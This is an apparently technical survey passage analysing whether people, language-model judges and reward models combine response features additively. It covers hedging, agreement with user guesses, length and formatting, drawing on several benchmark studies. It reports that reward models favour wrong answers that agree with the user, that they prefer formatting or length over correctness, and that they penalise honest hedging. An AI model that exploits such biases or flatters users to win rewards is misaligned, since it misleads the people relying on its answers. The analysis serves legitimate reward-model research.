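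The language model's lead seems to come mostly from information missing from the criteria, rather than from its ability to represent interactions of any order. The paper tests this by trying to rebuild the language model's score from the criteria, using trees that can represent curves and interactions. Across twelve tasks, the median rank correlation between the rebuilt score and the real one is only 0.56. The paper then takes the part of the score that the trees could not rebuild and adds it to the criteria. For the stories, this raises AUC from 0.665 to 0.773, which closes 85% of the gap. For decisions to accept or reject papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, it closes 59%.

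So most of the lead on the stories comes from the language model using properties that aren't on the list or measuring the listed ones better, rather than from combining the listed criteria more cleverly. The paper estimates that a perfect grader would raise the AUC of the criteria by at most 0.031 on any task, which is far too little to explain the gap for stories. That bound is larger than the gaps for the bounties, but the paper reports that the text-reading model would stay ahead on every task even with a perfect grader.

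The properties that the criteria miss are hard to name. Two people who read texts that the criteria had misjudged often mentioned clear writing, novelty or a twist. A language model that was shown such texts wrote 16 or 17 new criteria for each of several tasks. Adding them to the list made no difference for stories and raised AUC by 0.017 for ICLR papers, where the confidence interval included zero.

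A missing feature may well be an interaction among simpler features that nobody measured. A plot twist, for example, is a relation between a story's ending and what came before it. People's choices look nearly additive in the criteria researchers wrote down, but for stories those criteria miss much of what readers respond to.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* gives interactions a larger role. It reports that adding sentiment and politeness markers to a text-based model improved accuracy, and it attributes the improvement to interactions. The only evidence is the overall gain in accuracy, which could also come from curved effects of individual features or from the text-based model's failure to extract these features itself.

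A similar experiment in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* gave a different result. Adding the ten most informative criterion scores to the input of the paper's text-reading model changed AUC by at most 0.011 in nine comparisons within communities, and every confidence interval included zero. The exception was the selection of ICLR papers for special presentations, where the text-reading model was weak and the extra scores raised AUC by 0.045.

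### Weights that depend on the context

The near-additive results come from fitting one formula to many texts of the same kind, but the weights can differ between kinds. The paper's clearest example is Reddit moderation. The paper predicted whether moderators would remove a post, first with one formula for several communities and then with a separate formula for each, using the same criteria. For four communities with long posts, the shared formula had an AUC of 0.606. The separate formulas had AUCs 0.09 to 0.23 higher, reaching 0.837 for r/books. Communities evidently give the same criteria very different weights, or even weights with opposite signs.

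Separate formulas don't always improve predictions. On eight other tasks, fitting subfields separately did not close the gap with the text-reading model. The paper also tried sorting texts automatically into groups and fitting separate weights to each. This lowered AUC by 0.058 for stories and by 0.027 for peer review. The paper attributes the drop to the size of the groups, which had 5 to 25 times less data than the whole collection. Separate weights improve predictions only if the groups differ enough to make up for having less data to fit each one.

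*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* uses ratings from 1,396 participants, who each put questions to up to four chatbots at a time and rated every answer from 1 to 100. The paper compares answers to the same prompt, so easy or popular questions can't distort the feature weights. It finds that an answer's length counts for more when the prompt is long and when the topic is controversial.

The weight given to a feature also depends on the person, which is another interaction that hardly improves predictions. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even if they had made the request in an earlier conversation. Information about the individual improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of all participants together improved them by 1.11 points. The differences between people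 were stable, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate anyone's weights well.

A reward model receives the prompt as input, so it can learn that length matters more for some requests than for others. But it usually has no information about who is asking, so it has to average over people who like long answers and people who don't.

Votes on Compar:IA, a French public website, provide further evidence about context. The site is an arena, where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fitted a Bradley-Terry formula with terms for formatting to about 137,000 votes. One standard deviation more bold text went with 30.1% higher odds of winning in conversations with a single question, but only 7.4% higher odds in longer conversations. Users choose whether to continue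 a conversation, so the longer ones may differ in many other ways.

Averaging across tasks can hide an interaction. Zilinskas and colleagues found that code blocks had almost no association with winning over all votes (+0.8%). When they sorted the prompts by task, code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning for coding requests and 6.1% lower odds for writing requests. Because the association changes sign, no change of scale can remove the interaction. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers sorted prompts with untested keyword rules and did not correct for multiple comparisons. The pattern itself is unsurprising, since code blocks are useful in answers to coding requests but rarely wanted in writing such as letters.

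### A test of interactions that could not find them

Zilinskas and colleagues also looked for interactions between the formatting features. For each of the ten pairs of five features, they multiplied the difference between answers A and B in one feature, such as bold text, by the difference in the other, such as headings. None of these products had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests, so they kept the additive formula.

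This test could not have detected the kind of interaction that matters here, so its result is not direct evidence of additivity. Suppose an answer earns a bonus for having both bold text and headings. If A has both and B has neither, the difference (A minus B) is +1 for each feature, and the product of the differences is +1. If the answers swap places, both differences become −1 and the product is still +1, even though the bonus now favors B. Since users see the answers in a balanced order, the estimated effect of the product will be close to zero however large the bonus is.

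The right term is bold times headings in A minus bold times headings in B. It changes sign when the answers swap places, as the log-odds of A winning must. The comparisons between long and short conversations and between tasks also meet this requirement, because they multiply a single difference by a property of the conversation.

Adding the ten products improved the overall fit by more than chance would predict, though with so many votes even a tiny effect is statistically significant. That improvement isn't evidence of a bonus for combined formatting either, for the reason above.

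Another arena result may reflect an interaction. Vocabulary variety went with 16.5% higher odds among longer answers but only 4.5% among shorter ones. People may value varied vocabulary more in a long text. But noise may instead have weakened the association for short answers, because the measure averages over a moving window of 50 words and a short text contains fewer windows. Length had the opposite pattern, with 44.6% higher odds among shorter answers and 6.3% among longer ones. An additive formula allows this pattern, which we would expect if extra words add less and less.

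### How confounding changes the weights

Interactions aside, the individual weights in an additive formula can be unreliable because they can depend on which other features the formula includes. In the arena data, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text goes with 27.0% higher odds of winning when the formula includes no other formatting features, but only 19.0% higher odds when it also includes headings, lists, emoji and code blocks.

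Zilinskas and colleagues then added length and measures of language, such as readability and vocabulary variety. Some votes lacked these measures, so they refitted the formatting formula to the remaining 127,092 votes to compare both formulas on the same data. Adding the measures lowered the estimate for bold text from 20.4% to 11.0%, or from 0.19 to 0.10 on the log-odds scale, where the score is additive. Almost half of the apparent effect of bold text was therefore shared with length and language.

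All these formulas also include a term for each chatbot. Without those terms, the fullest formula's estimate for bold text would be 29.1% instead of 11.0%, because some popular chatbots use a lot of bold text and users may like them for other reasons. Lists were associated with 16.8% higher odds when no other formatting feature was included, but with only 1.7% higher odds in the fullest formula, which was not significant.

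Different additive formulas can give bold text a large or a small weight on the same data, without any interactions. The formula with the most features isn't necessarily the right one. Longer answers may be more complete, and bold text may help readers find the main point, so controlling for length may remove part of what makes an answer good. A regression on existing votes can't separate these possibilities. Separating them would require an experiment that adds or removes bold text without changing the words.

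### Language-model judges

Researchers can ask a judge for thousands of separate opinions about the same responses, which allows a kind of regression that is harder to do with people. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 judges chose between the responses in 50,013 pairs and also said which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. A linear formula with one weight per attribute predicted a judge's overall choice with an average accuracy of about 82%.

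The weights differed between judges, even when the researchers used the same attribute opinions for all of them. For example, Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness. Noise alone doesn't explain these differences, because weights fitted to two halves of a judge's data were very similar.

Cao and colleagues warn against reading 82% as a measure of how additive the judges are. A linear formula makes the weights easy to interpret, but its success doesn't imply that judges combine attributes linearly. To find out what interactions add, we would need the accuracy of a second, more flexible formula on the same opinions. The 18% of choices that the formula gets wrong could reflect interactions, attributes missing from the list, or inconsistency in the judge. The formula also uses only which response has more of an attribute, so it can't distinguish a slightly clearer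 response from a much clearer one.

Adding products of the attribute comparisons would not fix this, for the same reason as in the French arena. If response A is both clearer and more detailed, the product of the two comparisons is +1, and it stays +1 when the responses swap places. Researchers would need the judge to grade each response separately.

Cao and colleagues also adapted four judges to match outside labels, either by refitting the 87 weights or by fine-tuning the judge itself. With 256 labels from each data source, refitting the weights was more accurate for all four judges. With all the training data, fine-tuning was more accurate for three of the four, by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. They suggest that one set of weights per source can't capture trade-offs that depend on the question. That is plausible, but fine-tuning also lets a judge respond to properties outside the list,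 so its advantage, like the text-reading model's lead over the criteria, may come from those properties rather than from interactions.

The weights that best fit the labels also differ between datasets. The preferred response tends to be more verbose in Nectar, a dataset of AI-generated preferences, but less verbose in a benchmark built from repeated attempts at the same tasks. The two datasets differ in both their prompts and the source of their labels, so we can't tell which difference reverses the effect of verbosity.

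Another measure, "schematic adherence", is the share of the variance in a judge's overall verdicts (R²) that its marks on the individual criteria of a grading scheme can explain. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) calculate it by fitting polynomials that include interaction terms. They treat the unexplained variance as a sign of bias in the judge.

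Published values of this R² range from 0.10 to 0.74, depending on the judge. Each is the larger of two values, one from a linear formula and one from a polynomial. The polynomial includes the linear formula as a special case, so if researchers fit both to the same verdicts by least squares, the polynomial's R² is always at least as high. The larger value alone therefore doesn't show how much the polynomial improves on the linear formula. A judge with an R² of 0.74 might combine its marks linearly or rely heavily on interactions.

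The maximum is more informative when R² is low. If a polynomial explains only 10% of the variance, its curves and pairwise interactions can't account for more than 10% either. Most of the variance in that judge's verdicts must come from properties outside the listed criteria, noise, or a use of the criteria too complicated for the polynomial to represent. Feuer and colleagues are right that such a judge doesn't follow its grading scheme, but its low R² isn't evidence that it combines the criteria through interactions.

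### Reward models

There is less regression evidence on reward models themselves. *SEAL* (Revel et al., 2025) regressed reward models' scores on features that a language model had labelled in the responses. Those scores are the right quantity to predict, but the formula was linear, and its coefficients are average effects. A coefficient near zero could mean that the feature has no effect on the score, or that it raises the scores of some responses and lowers those of others, as hedging does in the table of four answers.

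*What do Reward Models Memorize?* trained reward models on many overlapping parts of two collections of human comparisons. For each pair of responses, it measured the average probability that the reward models gave to the response people had chosen, separately for models that had and had not seen the pair in training. It then trained a small neural network, a more flexible surrogate than an additive formula, to predict these probabilities from the differences between the responses in 84 features, such as complexity, politeness and emotion, together with information about the users and chatbots.

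For pairs that the reward models had seen in training, the network explained 56% of the variance in one collection and 63% in the other. For unseen pairs, it explained 52% and 38%. So a list of named features can account for a good part of a reward model's behaviour. The network can represent interactions between features, but the main analysis doesn't compare it with an additive formula, so we can't tell whether interactions improved its predictions.

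Even if the network far outperformed an additive formula, the result would be hard to interpret. The network predicts a probability, and features can seem to interact on that scale even if the score is purely additive. This distortion is probably large here, because most pairs have probabilities close to 1, where the logistic curve is nearly flat.

The predictors also include facts that aren't properties of the response text. In one collection, the strongest predictor was the identity of the chatbots that wrote the responses. The size of the user's preference for the chosen response was another strong predictor for pairs seen in training. The 84 features alone would explain less than the published figures suggest.

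On pairs that they had not seen in training, the reward models tended to favour the longer or more complex response even when people had preferred the other one. They ranked such exceptions correctly mainly when they had memorised them. The ratings in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* suggest that people's taste for length depends on the request. If so, these reward models may have learned the average effect of length and missed much of its interaction with the request, which would make them more additive than the people whose preferences they were trained to predict. But the exceptions could also be noise in people's choices, in which case there was no general rule to learn.

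A fairly simple direct test would be to score a large set of responses to the same prompts with a public reward model, then fit linear formulas, curves and trees to the scores instead of to wins and losses. Any variation the best surrogate failed to explain would then come from missing features, badly measured features or the limits of the surrogate, rather than from inconsistent voters.

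## Controlled tests of hedging, agreement, length and formatting against correctness

Fein and colleagues wrote their own responses to avoid relying on combinations of features that are rare in existing ones. They used more than 27,000 test questions with known answers from four collections: GSM8K-MC (school mathematics), MMLU (57 academic subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong options) and BigBench (a mixture of reasoning tasks). They added a particular feature, such as a hedge, to the answers and scored them with five public reward models.

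Four of these models, three from the Skywork series and one from the research institute AllenAI, are recent and do well on general tests of reward models. Their names include the language model each was built on and its size in billions of parameters. The remaining model, DeBERTa, is older and weaker.

### Why hedging needs an interaction

In Fein and colleagues' ideal order, a hedge moves a correct answer down and a wrong answer up. No additive score can do both, because a hedge would change the score of every answer to a given question by the same amount, in the same direction.

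- The correct answer must not gain from a hedge, so h ≤ 0.
- The wrong answer must not lose from a hedge, so h ≥ 0.

Both conditions hold only if h = 0, so any additive score with a nonzero term for hedging violates the order. Neither condition includes the points for correctness, so increasing them doesn't help. Letting h vary by question doesn't help either, because both conditions apply to the same question. If hedging lowers the correct answer's score by p points and raises the wrong answer's score by q points, the interaction is p + q.

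With h = 0, hedging does not affect the score, so training on the score does not encourage the policy to hedge when it is likely to be wrong. A reward model can only estimate whether an answer is right, so at best it can penalize hedges on answers it rates as probably correct and reward them on the rest.

### A penalty that hid an interaction

Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". All five models usually scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge. Averaged over the four question sets, the hedged version scored higher 5% of the time with two of the Skywork models and 34% of the time with DeBERTa. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, where the hedged wrong answer scored higher 63% of the time.

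The models also scored correct answers above wrong ones less often when the correct answer contained a hedge and the wrong one was direct. Their accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa, whose accuracy was close to chance anyway, to 30.6 points for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

These results look like a fixed penalty for hedging, but a large penalty can hide an interaction. Suppose we take scores that follow the ideal order and subtract three points from both hedged answers:

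| | Direct | Hedged, ideal | Hedged, after subtracting three points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | 1 | 2 | −1 |

As in the experiment, hedging now lowers both scores, and the wrong, direct answer scores higher than the correct, hedged one. The drop is four points for the correct answer and two for the wrong one, so the interaction is still two points. Adding the three points back to both hedged scores would restore the ideal order.

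Fein and colleagues similarly altered the real models, removing the direction in each network's internal state that separates hedged answers from direct ones. Hedging a correct answer then changed average accuracy by less than four points in every model. The effect of a hedge also came to depend on whether the model had ranked the answers correctly without hedges. The direct version of the right answer beat the hedged version in 59% to 72% of cases, depending on the model, when that ranking had been correct, but in only 33% to 48% when it had been wrong.

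This difference doesn't by itself show that hedging interacts with correctness, because both figures come from correct answers to different questions. A score could be additive on every question and still produce both figures if it penalized hedges on easy questions and rewarded them on hard ones.

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same questions is a stricter test. If the score is additive for each question, a hedge that lowers the score of the right answer also lowers the score of the wrong one. The direct version should therefore win equally often for right and wrong answers. We can make this comparison from the published rates, averaged over the four question sets:

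| Share of questions on which the direct version scored higher | Right answers, before removal | Wrong answers, before removal | Right answers, after removal | Wrong answers, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 97% | 95% | 58% | 40% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 95% | 87% | 63% | 36% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 95% | 95% | 53% | 40% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 89% | 74% | 62% | 30% |
| DeBERTa | 62% | 66% | 50% | 54% |

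The figures for right answers are approximate because they combine the questions a model ranked correctly with those it ranked wrongly, weighted by its average accuracy. After the removal, all four newer models scored most right answers higher without a hedge and most wrong answers higher with one, a pattern that an additive score can't produce.

The clearest case doesn't depend on the approximation. On GSM8K-MC, Skywork-Qwen-8B scored the direct version of the right answer higher on 74% of the questions it had ranked correctly and 61% of the others, so the overall share is between 61% and 74%. For wrong answers, the share was 34%.

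Before the removal, the AllenAI model showed a clear difference between right and wrong answers, and Skywork-Qwen-8B showed a smaller one. On PlausibleQA, the AllenAI model scored the direct version of the right answer higher on 85% of the questions it ranked correctly but on only 24% of the others. For the other two Skywork models, the shares are too close to 100% to be informative, because a loss of four points counts the same as a loss of two.

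A large main effect therefore probably masked a useful interaction in at least some of these models. Alternatively, the correction may have created part of the interaction, because it can change the scores of some hedged answers more than others. The average score of each of the four kinds of answer, before and after the correction, would settle this, but Fein and colleagues report only how often one kind outscores another.

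### Confidence labels

Fein and colleagues also tested stated confidence by adding "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and recording which label gave the highest score. If each label were worth a fixed number of points, the same label would score highest on every question. They therefore measured the correlation between the highest-scoring label and whether the model ranked the correct answer first.

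The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 0.07 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and zero for DeBERTa. So in the four newer models, the value of a label varied with the question in a useful direction, though weakly.

Removing the directions associated with the labels raised the correlation to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 0.15 for the smaller Qwen model, but lowered it to 0.13 and 0.10 for the two Llama-based models. When Fein and colleagues removed only half as much, the correlation rose to 0.33 for the AllenAI model and stayed at 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B. In those two models, the same directions seem to carry both a general preference for certain labels and information about whether the model can answer the question, so removing the preference completely also removes some of that information.

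Only correct answers received labels in this comparison, so the result shows an interaction between the label and the question. It doesn't show whether a wrong answer to the same question would score higher with "low" than with "high".

### Agreement with the user

In the agreement test, the user's message includes a guess at the answer. Fein and colleagues kept the questions that a model answered correctly without a guess, and measured how often the model then agreed with a right or a wrong guess:

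| Model | Agreement with right guesses | Agreement with wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 95.9% | 23.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.3% | 30.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84.0% | 43.1% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6% | 58.3% |
| DeBERTa | 60.2% | 63.3% |

A reward model can favor agreement and still score the right answer higher, without any interaction between agreement and correctness. Suppose the right answer scores m points more than a wrong one when the user offers no guess, and agreeing with the user adds a points. The right answer's lead is then m + a if the user guesses right and m − a if the user guesses wrong, so it scores higher in both cases as long as a is positive and smaller than m.

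Adding a fixed bonus for agreement to the score for correctness may even be the best rule. If users guess right more often than chance, a guess is evidence about the answer, and independent pieces of evidence combine by adding their log-odds. With a fixed bonus, the guess would then determine the model's choice only when the model's own evidence is weak. By this standard, the AllenAI model's bonus is too large, since the model accepted nearly every right guess but also more than half of the wrong ones.

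DeBERTa's results don't fit a fixed bonus *a*. On a question it had answered correctly, it could reject a right guess only if *a* were negative and accept a wrong one only if *a* were positive. It rejected 40% of right guesses and accepted 63% of wrong ones. These rates add up to just over 100%, so if they cover the same questions, DeBERTa made both errors on some of them.

The correction that worked for hedging worked badly for agreement. Fein and colleagues tested it with wrong guesses on questions that the models had originally answered correctly, and with right guesses, which can help, on questions that they had originally answered wrongly. Averaged over all models and question sets, the correction lowered agreement with wrong guesses from 44% to 38% and agreement with right guesses from 51% to 27%. With the AllenAI model on GSM8K-MC, agreement with right guesses fell from 96% to 28%,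 while agreement with wrong guesses rose from 76% to 89%.

The formula above explains why both rates usually fell. Reducing the bonus, a, lowers the score of whichever answer the user suggested, which helps when the guess is wrong and hurts when it is right. To reduce only agreement with wrong guesses, a correction would have to make the bonus depend on whether the guess is right, which is an interaction.

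The networks' internal states provide little basis for such a correction. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on these states to separate agreement with right guesses from agreement with wrong ones. Its AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 across the five models, where 0.5 is chance. In the helpful cases, the model had also ranked the right answer too low before seeing the guess, so its own ranking did not indicate which guesses should receive a bonus.

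### Length

For the length test, Fein and colleagues had a language model solve school mathematics problems 100 times each, and picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The language model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

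| Model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa was at chance when the two solutions had similar lengths, but it heavily rewarded the verbose one when the lengths differed. The newer models penalized verbose solutions. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they selected training data to remove the preference for long responses. The rewriting may also have caused some of the drop, if it added padding or mistakes that made the longer solutions worse.

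This experiment can't measure an interaction between length and correctness because it has no verbose wrong solution. Suppose a reward model gives the concise correct solution 4 points, the concise wrong one 2 and the verbose correct one 2.5. If the score is additive, verbosity also lowers the wrong solution's score by 1.5 points, to 0.5. If the verbose wrong solution gets 2 instead, verbosity lowers the score only when the solution is correct. The table would be the same in both cases.

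Researchers could create the missing version by applying the same rewriting prompt to the incorrect solution. They would have to check that the language model didn't fix the error while explaining each step.

The penalty for verbosity also seems to be limited to certain kinds of text. On the varied responses of RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, all five models tended to score longer responses higher, with rank correlations from 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B to 0.61 for DeBERTa. The effect of length on scores may therefore depend on the task, but these correlations don't control for quality, so the longer responses may have been better.

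### What RM-Bench can show about formatting

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that crosses correctness with style. It has 1,327 prompts in four areas: chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a right and a wrong response, each written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In the chat area, the wrong responses contain factual errors that the researchers had a language model insert.

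An example from Liu and colleagues shows how little an error can affect a reward model's score. A sentence correctly saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition scored 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" scored 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66. If the score were additive, the longer version of the correct sentence would score 4.67, but they don't report its score.

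In the full benchmark, every right response meets every wrong response to the same prompt, which makes nine comparisons. Suppose the score is additive for that prompt, with c points for correctness, d for detail and k for Markdown. The right response then leads by these amounts:

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise** | c | c − d | c − d − k |
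| **Right, detailed** | c + d | c | c − k |
| **Right, Markdown** | c + d + k | c + k | c |

On the diagonal, where the styles match, the lead is always c. For a given prompt, an additive score therefore gets all three comparisons right or all three wrong, so its accuracy over many prompts is the same in all three cells. If Markdown made a reward model less sensitive to errors, accuracy would probably be lower in the bottom right cell than in the top left.

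Confounding could still explain such a difference. In the chat area, the detailed wrong responses average 406 tokens and the detailed right ones 351, while both concise versions average 40. This length gap alone would make an additive score that rewards length do worse on the detailed pairs. A language model also wrote the concise versions as summaries, which may leave out the error.

Published results rarely allow this comparison, which requires separate accuracies for the three diagonal cells. The standard measures are averages: Easy for the cells below the diagonal, Normal for the diagonal and Hard for the cells above it. Liu and colleagues show all nine accuracies for only one reward model on chat prompts, as an example.

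Average accuracies on Easy, Normal and Hard are weak evidence of an interaction between style and correctness. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model that scored 90.5% on Easy, 73.2% on Normal and 29.9% on Hard for chat prompts. Compared with Normal, accuracy was 17 points higher when the right response had the better style and 43 points lower when it had the worse style. An additive score can produce a similar asymmetry. Suppose c varies across prompts along a bell curve with a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 1, and better style always adds 0.9 to a response's score. Accuracy is then 94% on Easy, 73% on Normal and 39% on Hard, because accuracy has less room to rise than to fall.

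An accuracy below 50% on Hard shows that style often affects the score more than correctness does. This can happen when the effects simply add, so it isn't evidence of an interaction either. The same reward model scored 96.9% on Hard for harmful requests that a chatbot should refuse. A sum can explain this too, if refusing rather than complying affects the score far more than any formatting does.

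### What happens when formatting loses its value

Correcting scores for style provides a better test. If style adds points independently of other features, removing those points should lower accuracy on Easy, raise it on Hard and leave it unchanged on Normal.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B. The models scored 73% to 76% on Normal but only 34% to 54% on Hard, where the wrong response has the better style. Suppressing internal features that respond to Markdown raised accuracy on Hard by 7.3 points on average and lowered accuracy on Easy by 5.1, while accuracy on Normal changed by only about one point. We would expect this pattern if formatting contributed a separate term to the score.

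This evidence is fairly weak, though, because Normal is an average of three cells, and changes in those cells could cancel. Accuracy also remained far higher on Easy than on Hard, probably in part because RM-Bench varies both length and Markdown, while Sun and colleagues targeted only Markdown.

Wang and colleagues changed the training data instead. They estimated how each training comparison affected accuracy on Easy, Normal and Hard, then gave the comparisons new weights and trained the reward model again. The results differed greatly between kinds of prompt:

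| Prompts | Easy, before → after | Normal, before → after | Hard, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Harmful requests | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |

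On chat prompts, the advantage of better style disappeared and accuracy on Normal barely changed, as expected if the score is additive. On code prompts, nothing changed. If a single style term applied to all prompts, retraining should have weakened it in both areas, so the reward model must have learned at least partly separate values for style in chat and in code. This is an interaction between style and the prompt, though the score could still be additive within each area.

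The last row of the table shows where style and substance are hardest to separate. The requests are harmless, so the right response answers them and the wrong one refuses. Accuracy on Normal fell by 17 points, so retraining affected more than style. Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to a small group of training comparisons whose rejected response was a short refusal. Giving these comparisons less weight weakens the preference for length, but it also weakens the penalty for refusing harmless requests.

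Sun and colleagues also tested politeness on one Skywork model. Adding a few polite phrases to the wrong responses lowered its accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. As in the length experiment, one condition is missing, because they didn't add the phrases to the right responses. The result shows that politeness can make up for errors, but not whether it raises the score more for a wrong response than for a right one.

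### What single-feature tests reveal

Two other experiments changed one feature at a time without controlling for correctness. They can show whether a feature's effect always has the same sign, but not whether the effect depends on the answer being right.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on Skywork data and asked people to judge the same pairs of responses. The models scored the version with more list-like structure higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people's choices matched the models' scores more often for structure than for any other feature. The models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, but people chose it in only 33.7%. The models scored the version with more technical jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, and people chose it in 20.9%. The models also scored the vaguer version higher in about 61% of pairs.

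If the longer version wins 60% of pairs, lengthening raised the scores of some responses and lowered those of others. The cause could be an interaction between length and the prompt or another feature, a score that rises with length and then falls, or differences in how the responses were rewritten.

Uneven rewriting is less of a concern in *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which took responses that contained a formatting pattern and removed only that pattern, producing 200 pairs for each pattern. The reward model FsfairX scored the version with bold text higher in 95.5% of pairs, the version with a list higher in 68.5% and the version with emoji higher in 15%. Bold text therefore had a nearly consistent positive effect and emoji a nearly consistent negative one, while the effect of a list depended on something the win rates don't identify.

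Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on data in which they had planted a preference for bold text, for lists or for both. Bold responses had a win rate of 88.0% when they planted only the preference for bold text and 83.0% when they planted both. The model could apparently learn both preferences with little interference, but the tests changed only one pattern at a time, so they don't show whether a response with both bold text and a list receives the sum of the two bonuses.

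A reward model can give a feature the right average effect and still apply it to the wrong responses. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattery, reward models chose the more agreeable version only slightly less often than people did, but their choices differed from those of the majority of human judges on 40.6% of the pairs.

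## How features are combined inside a reward model

As described earlier, the last layer of a reward model computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal state. If h is the vector, or list, of those several thousand numbers, the score is

r = w·h + b

where w holds one fixed weight for each number in h, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. Any interaction between features such as hedging and correctness must already be present in h, which a transformer, the kind of network inside modern chatbots, computes from the prompt and the response.

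Suppose h has just three numbers: c, g and c × g. Here c is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and g is +1 for a hedged answer and −1 for a direct one. With weights of 1, −1.5 and −0.5 and a constant of 1, the score is

r = 1 + c − 1.5g − 0.5(c × g)

The correct answer scores 4 without a hedge and 0 with one, and the wrong answer scores 1 without a hedge and −1 with one. These are the scores from the previous section, where a large penalty for hedging hid a two-point interaction. The last layer only adds, and the whole interaction comes from c × g, which earlier layers have already computed.

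### Splitting the score by layer

The vector h is itself a sum, because each block in a transformer adds its output to a running total. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) multiplied each block's output by w, which splits the score into one term per block. The split is exact apart from a final normalization step, which rescales the total by a factor that depends on all the blocks.

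Blocks can depend on each other even when the score is a sum of their terms. Nadaf also swapped each block's output between the better and the worse response to a prompt and measured the change in score. For one pair of responses and a 32-layer Skywork model, the largest terms came from the MLP blocks of the last three layers, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points. Swapping had the largest effect in the MLP blocks of the first two layers, at 30.3 and 11.5 points. The first layer's MLP block has a term of less than a point, so swapping its output can move the score by 30 points only if later blocks respond to that output.

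Over all 64 blocks, the rank correlation between the size of a block's term and the effect of swapping it was −0.45 for this pair and averaged −0.26 over three pairs. Three pairs are too few for a precise figure, but Nadaf is right to conclude that the terms describe where the score appears in the network, not what causes it.

### Finding a direction and removing it

In a real network, a feature such as hedging is usually spread over many of the numbers in h. Researchers look for a direction, a weighted combination of those numbers that changes when the feature changes. Fein and colleagues used the difference of means, which takes four steps:

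1. Write pairs of responses that differ only in the feature, such as the same answer with and without a hedge, and record h for each response.
2. Subtract the average h of the direct responses from the average h of the hedged ones, and divide the result by its length. This gives the direction p, a vector of length 1.
3. For any new response, compute p·h, which measures how far h extends along that direction.
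4. Remove that part, leaving h′ = h − (p·h)p, and compute the score from h′ as usual.

The new score is r′ = r − (p·h)(w·p). In the example with three numbers, the average h is (0, 1, 0) for the hedged answers and (0, −1, 0) for the direct ones, so p = (0, 1, 0). Removing this direction sets g to zero and leaves the other two numbers alone:

| Answer | h | Score | h′ | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
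| Correct, direct | (1, −1, −1) | 4 | (1, 0, −1) | 2.5 |
| Correct, hedged | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | (1, 0, 1) | 1.5 |
| Wrong, hedged | (−1, 1, −1) | −1 | (−1, 0, −1) | 0.5 |
| Wrong, direct | (−1, −1, 1) | 1 | (−1, 0, 1) | −0.5 |

The four answers are now in the ideal order. The main effect of hedging is gone, but the interaction is still two points because the c × g term has not changed. The win rates in the previous section suggest that something like this happened in the newer models that Fein and colleagues corrected.

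The result depends on the responses used to find the direction. Suppose we took them from the chatbot in the earlier confounding example, where 90% of answers are either correct and direct or wrong and hedged. The difference of means would then point partly towards "wrong", and removing it would also remove part of the score for correctness. The wrong, hedged answer would get the highest score, 1.52 points, compared with 1.48 for the correct, direct answer. Fein and colleagues avoided this by writing both versions of every answer themselves.

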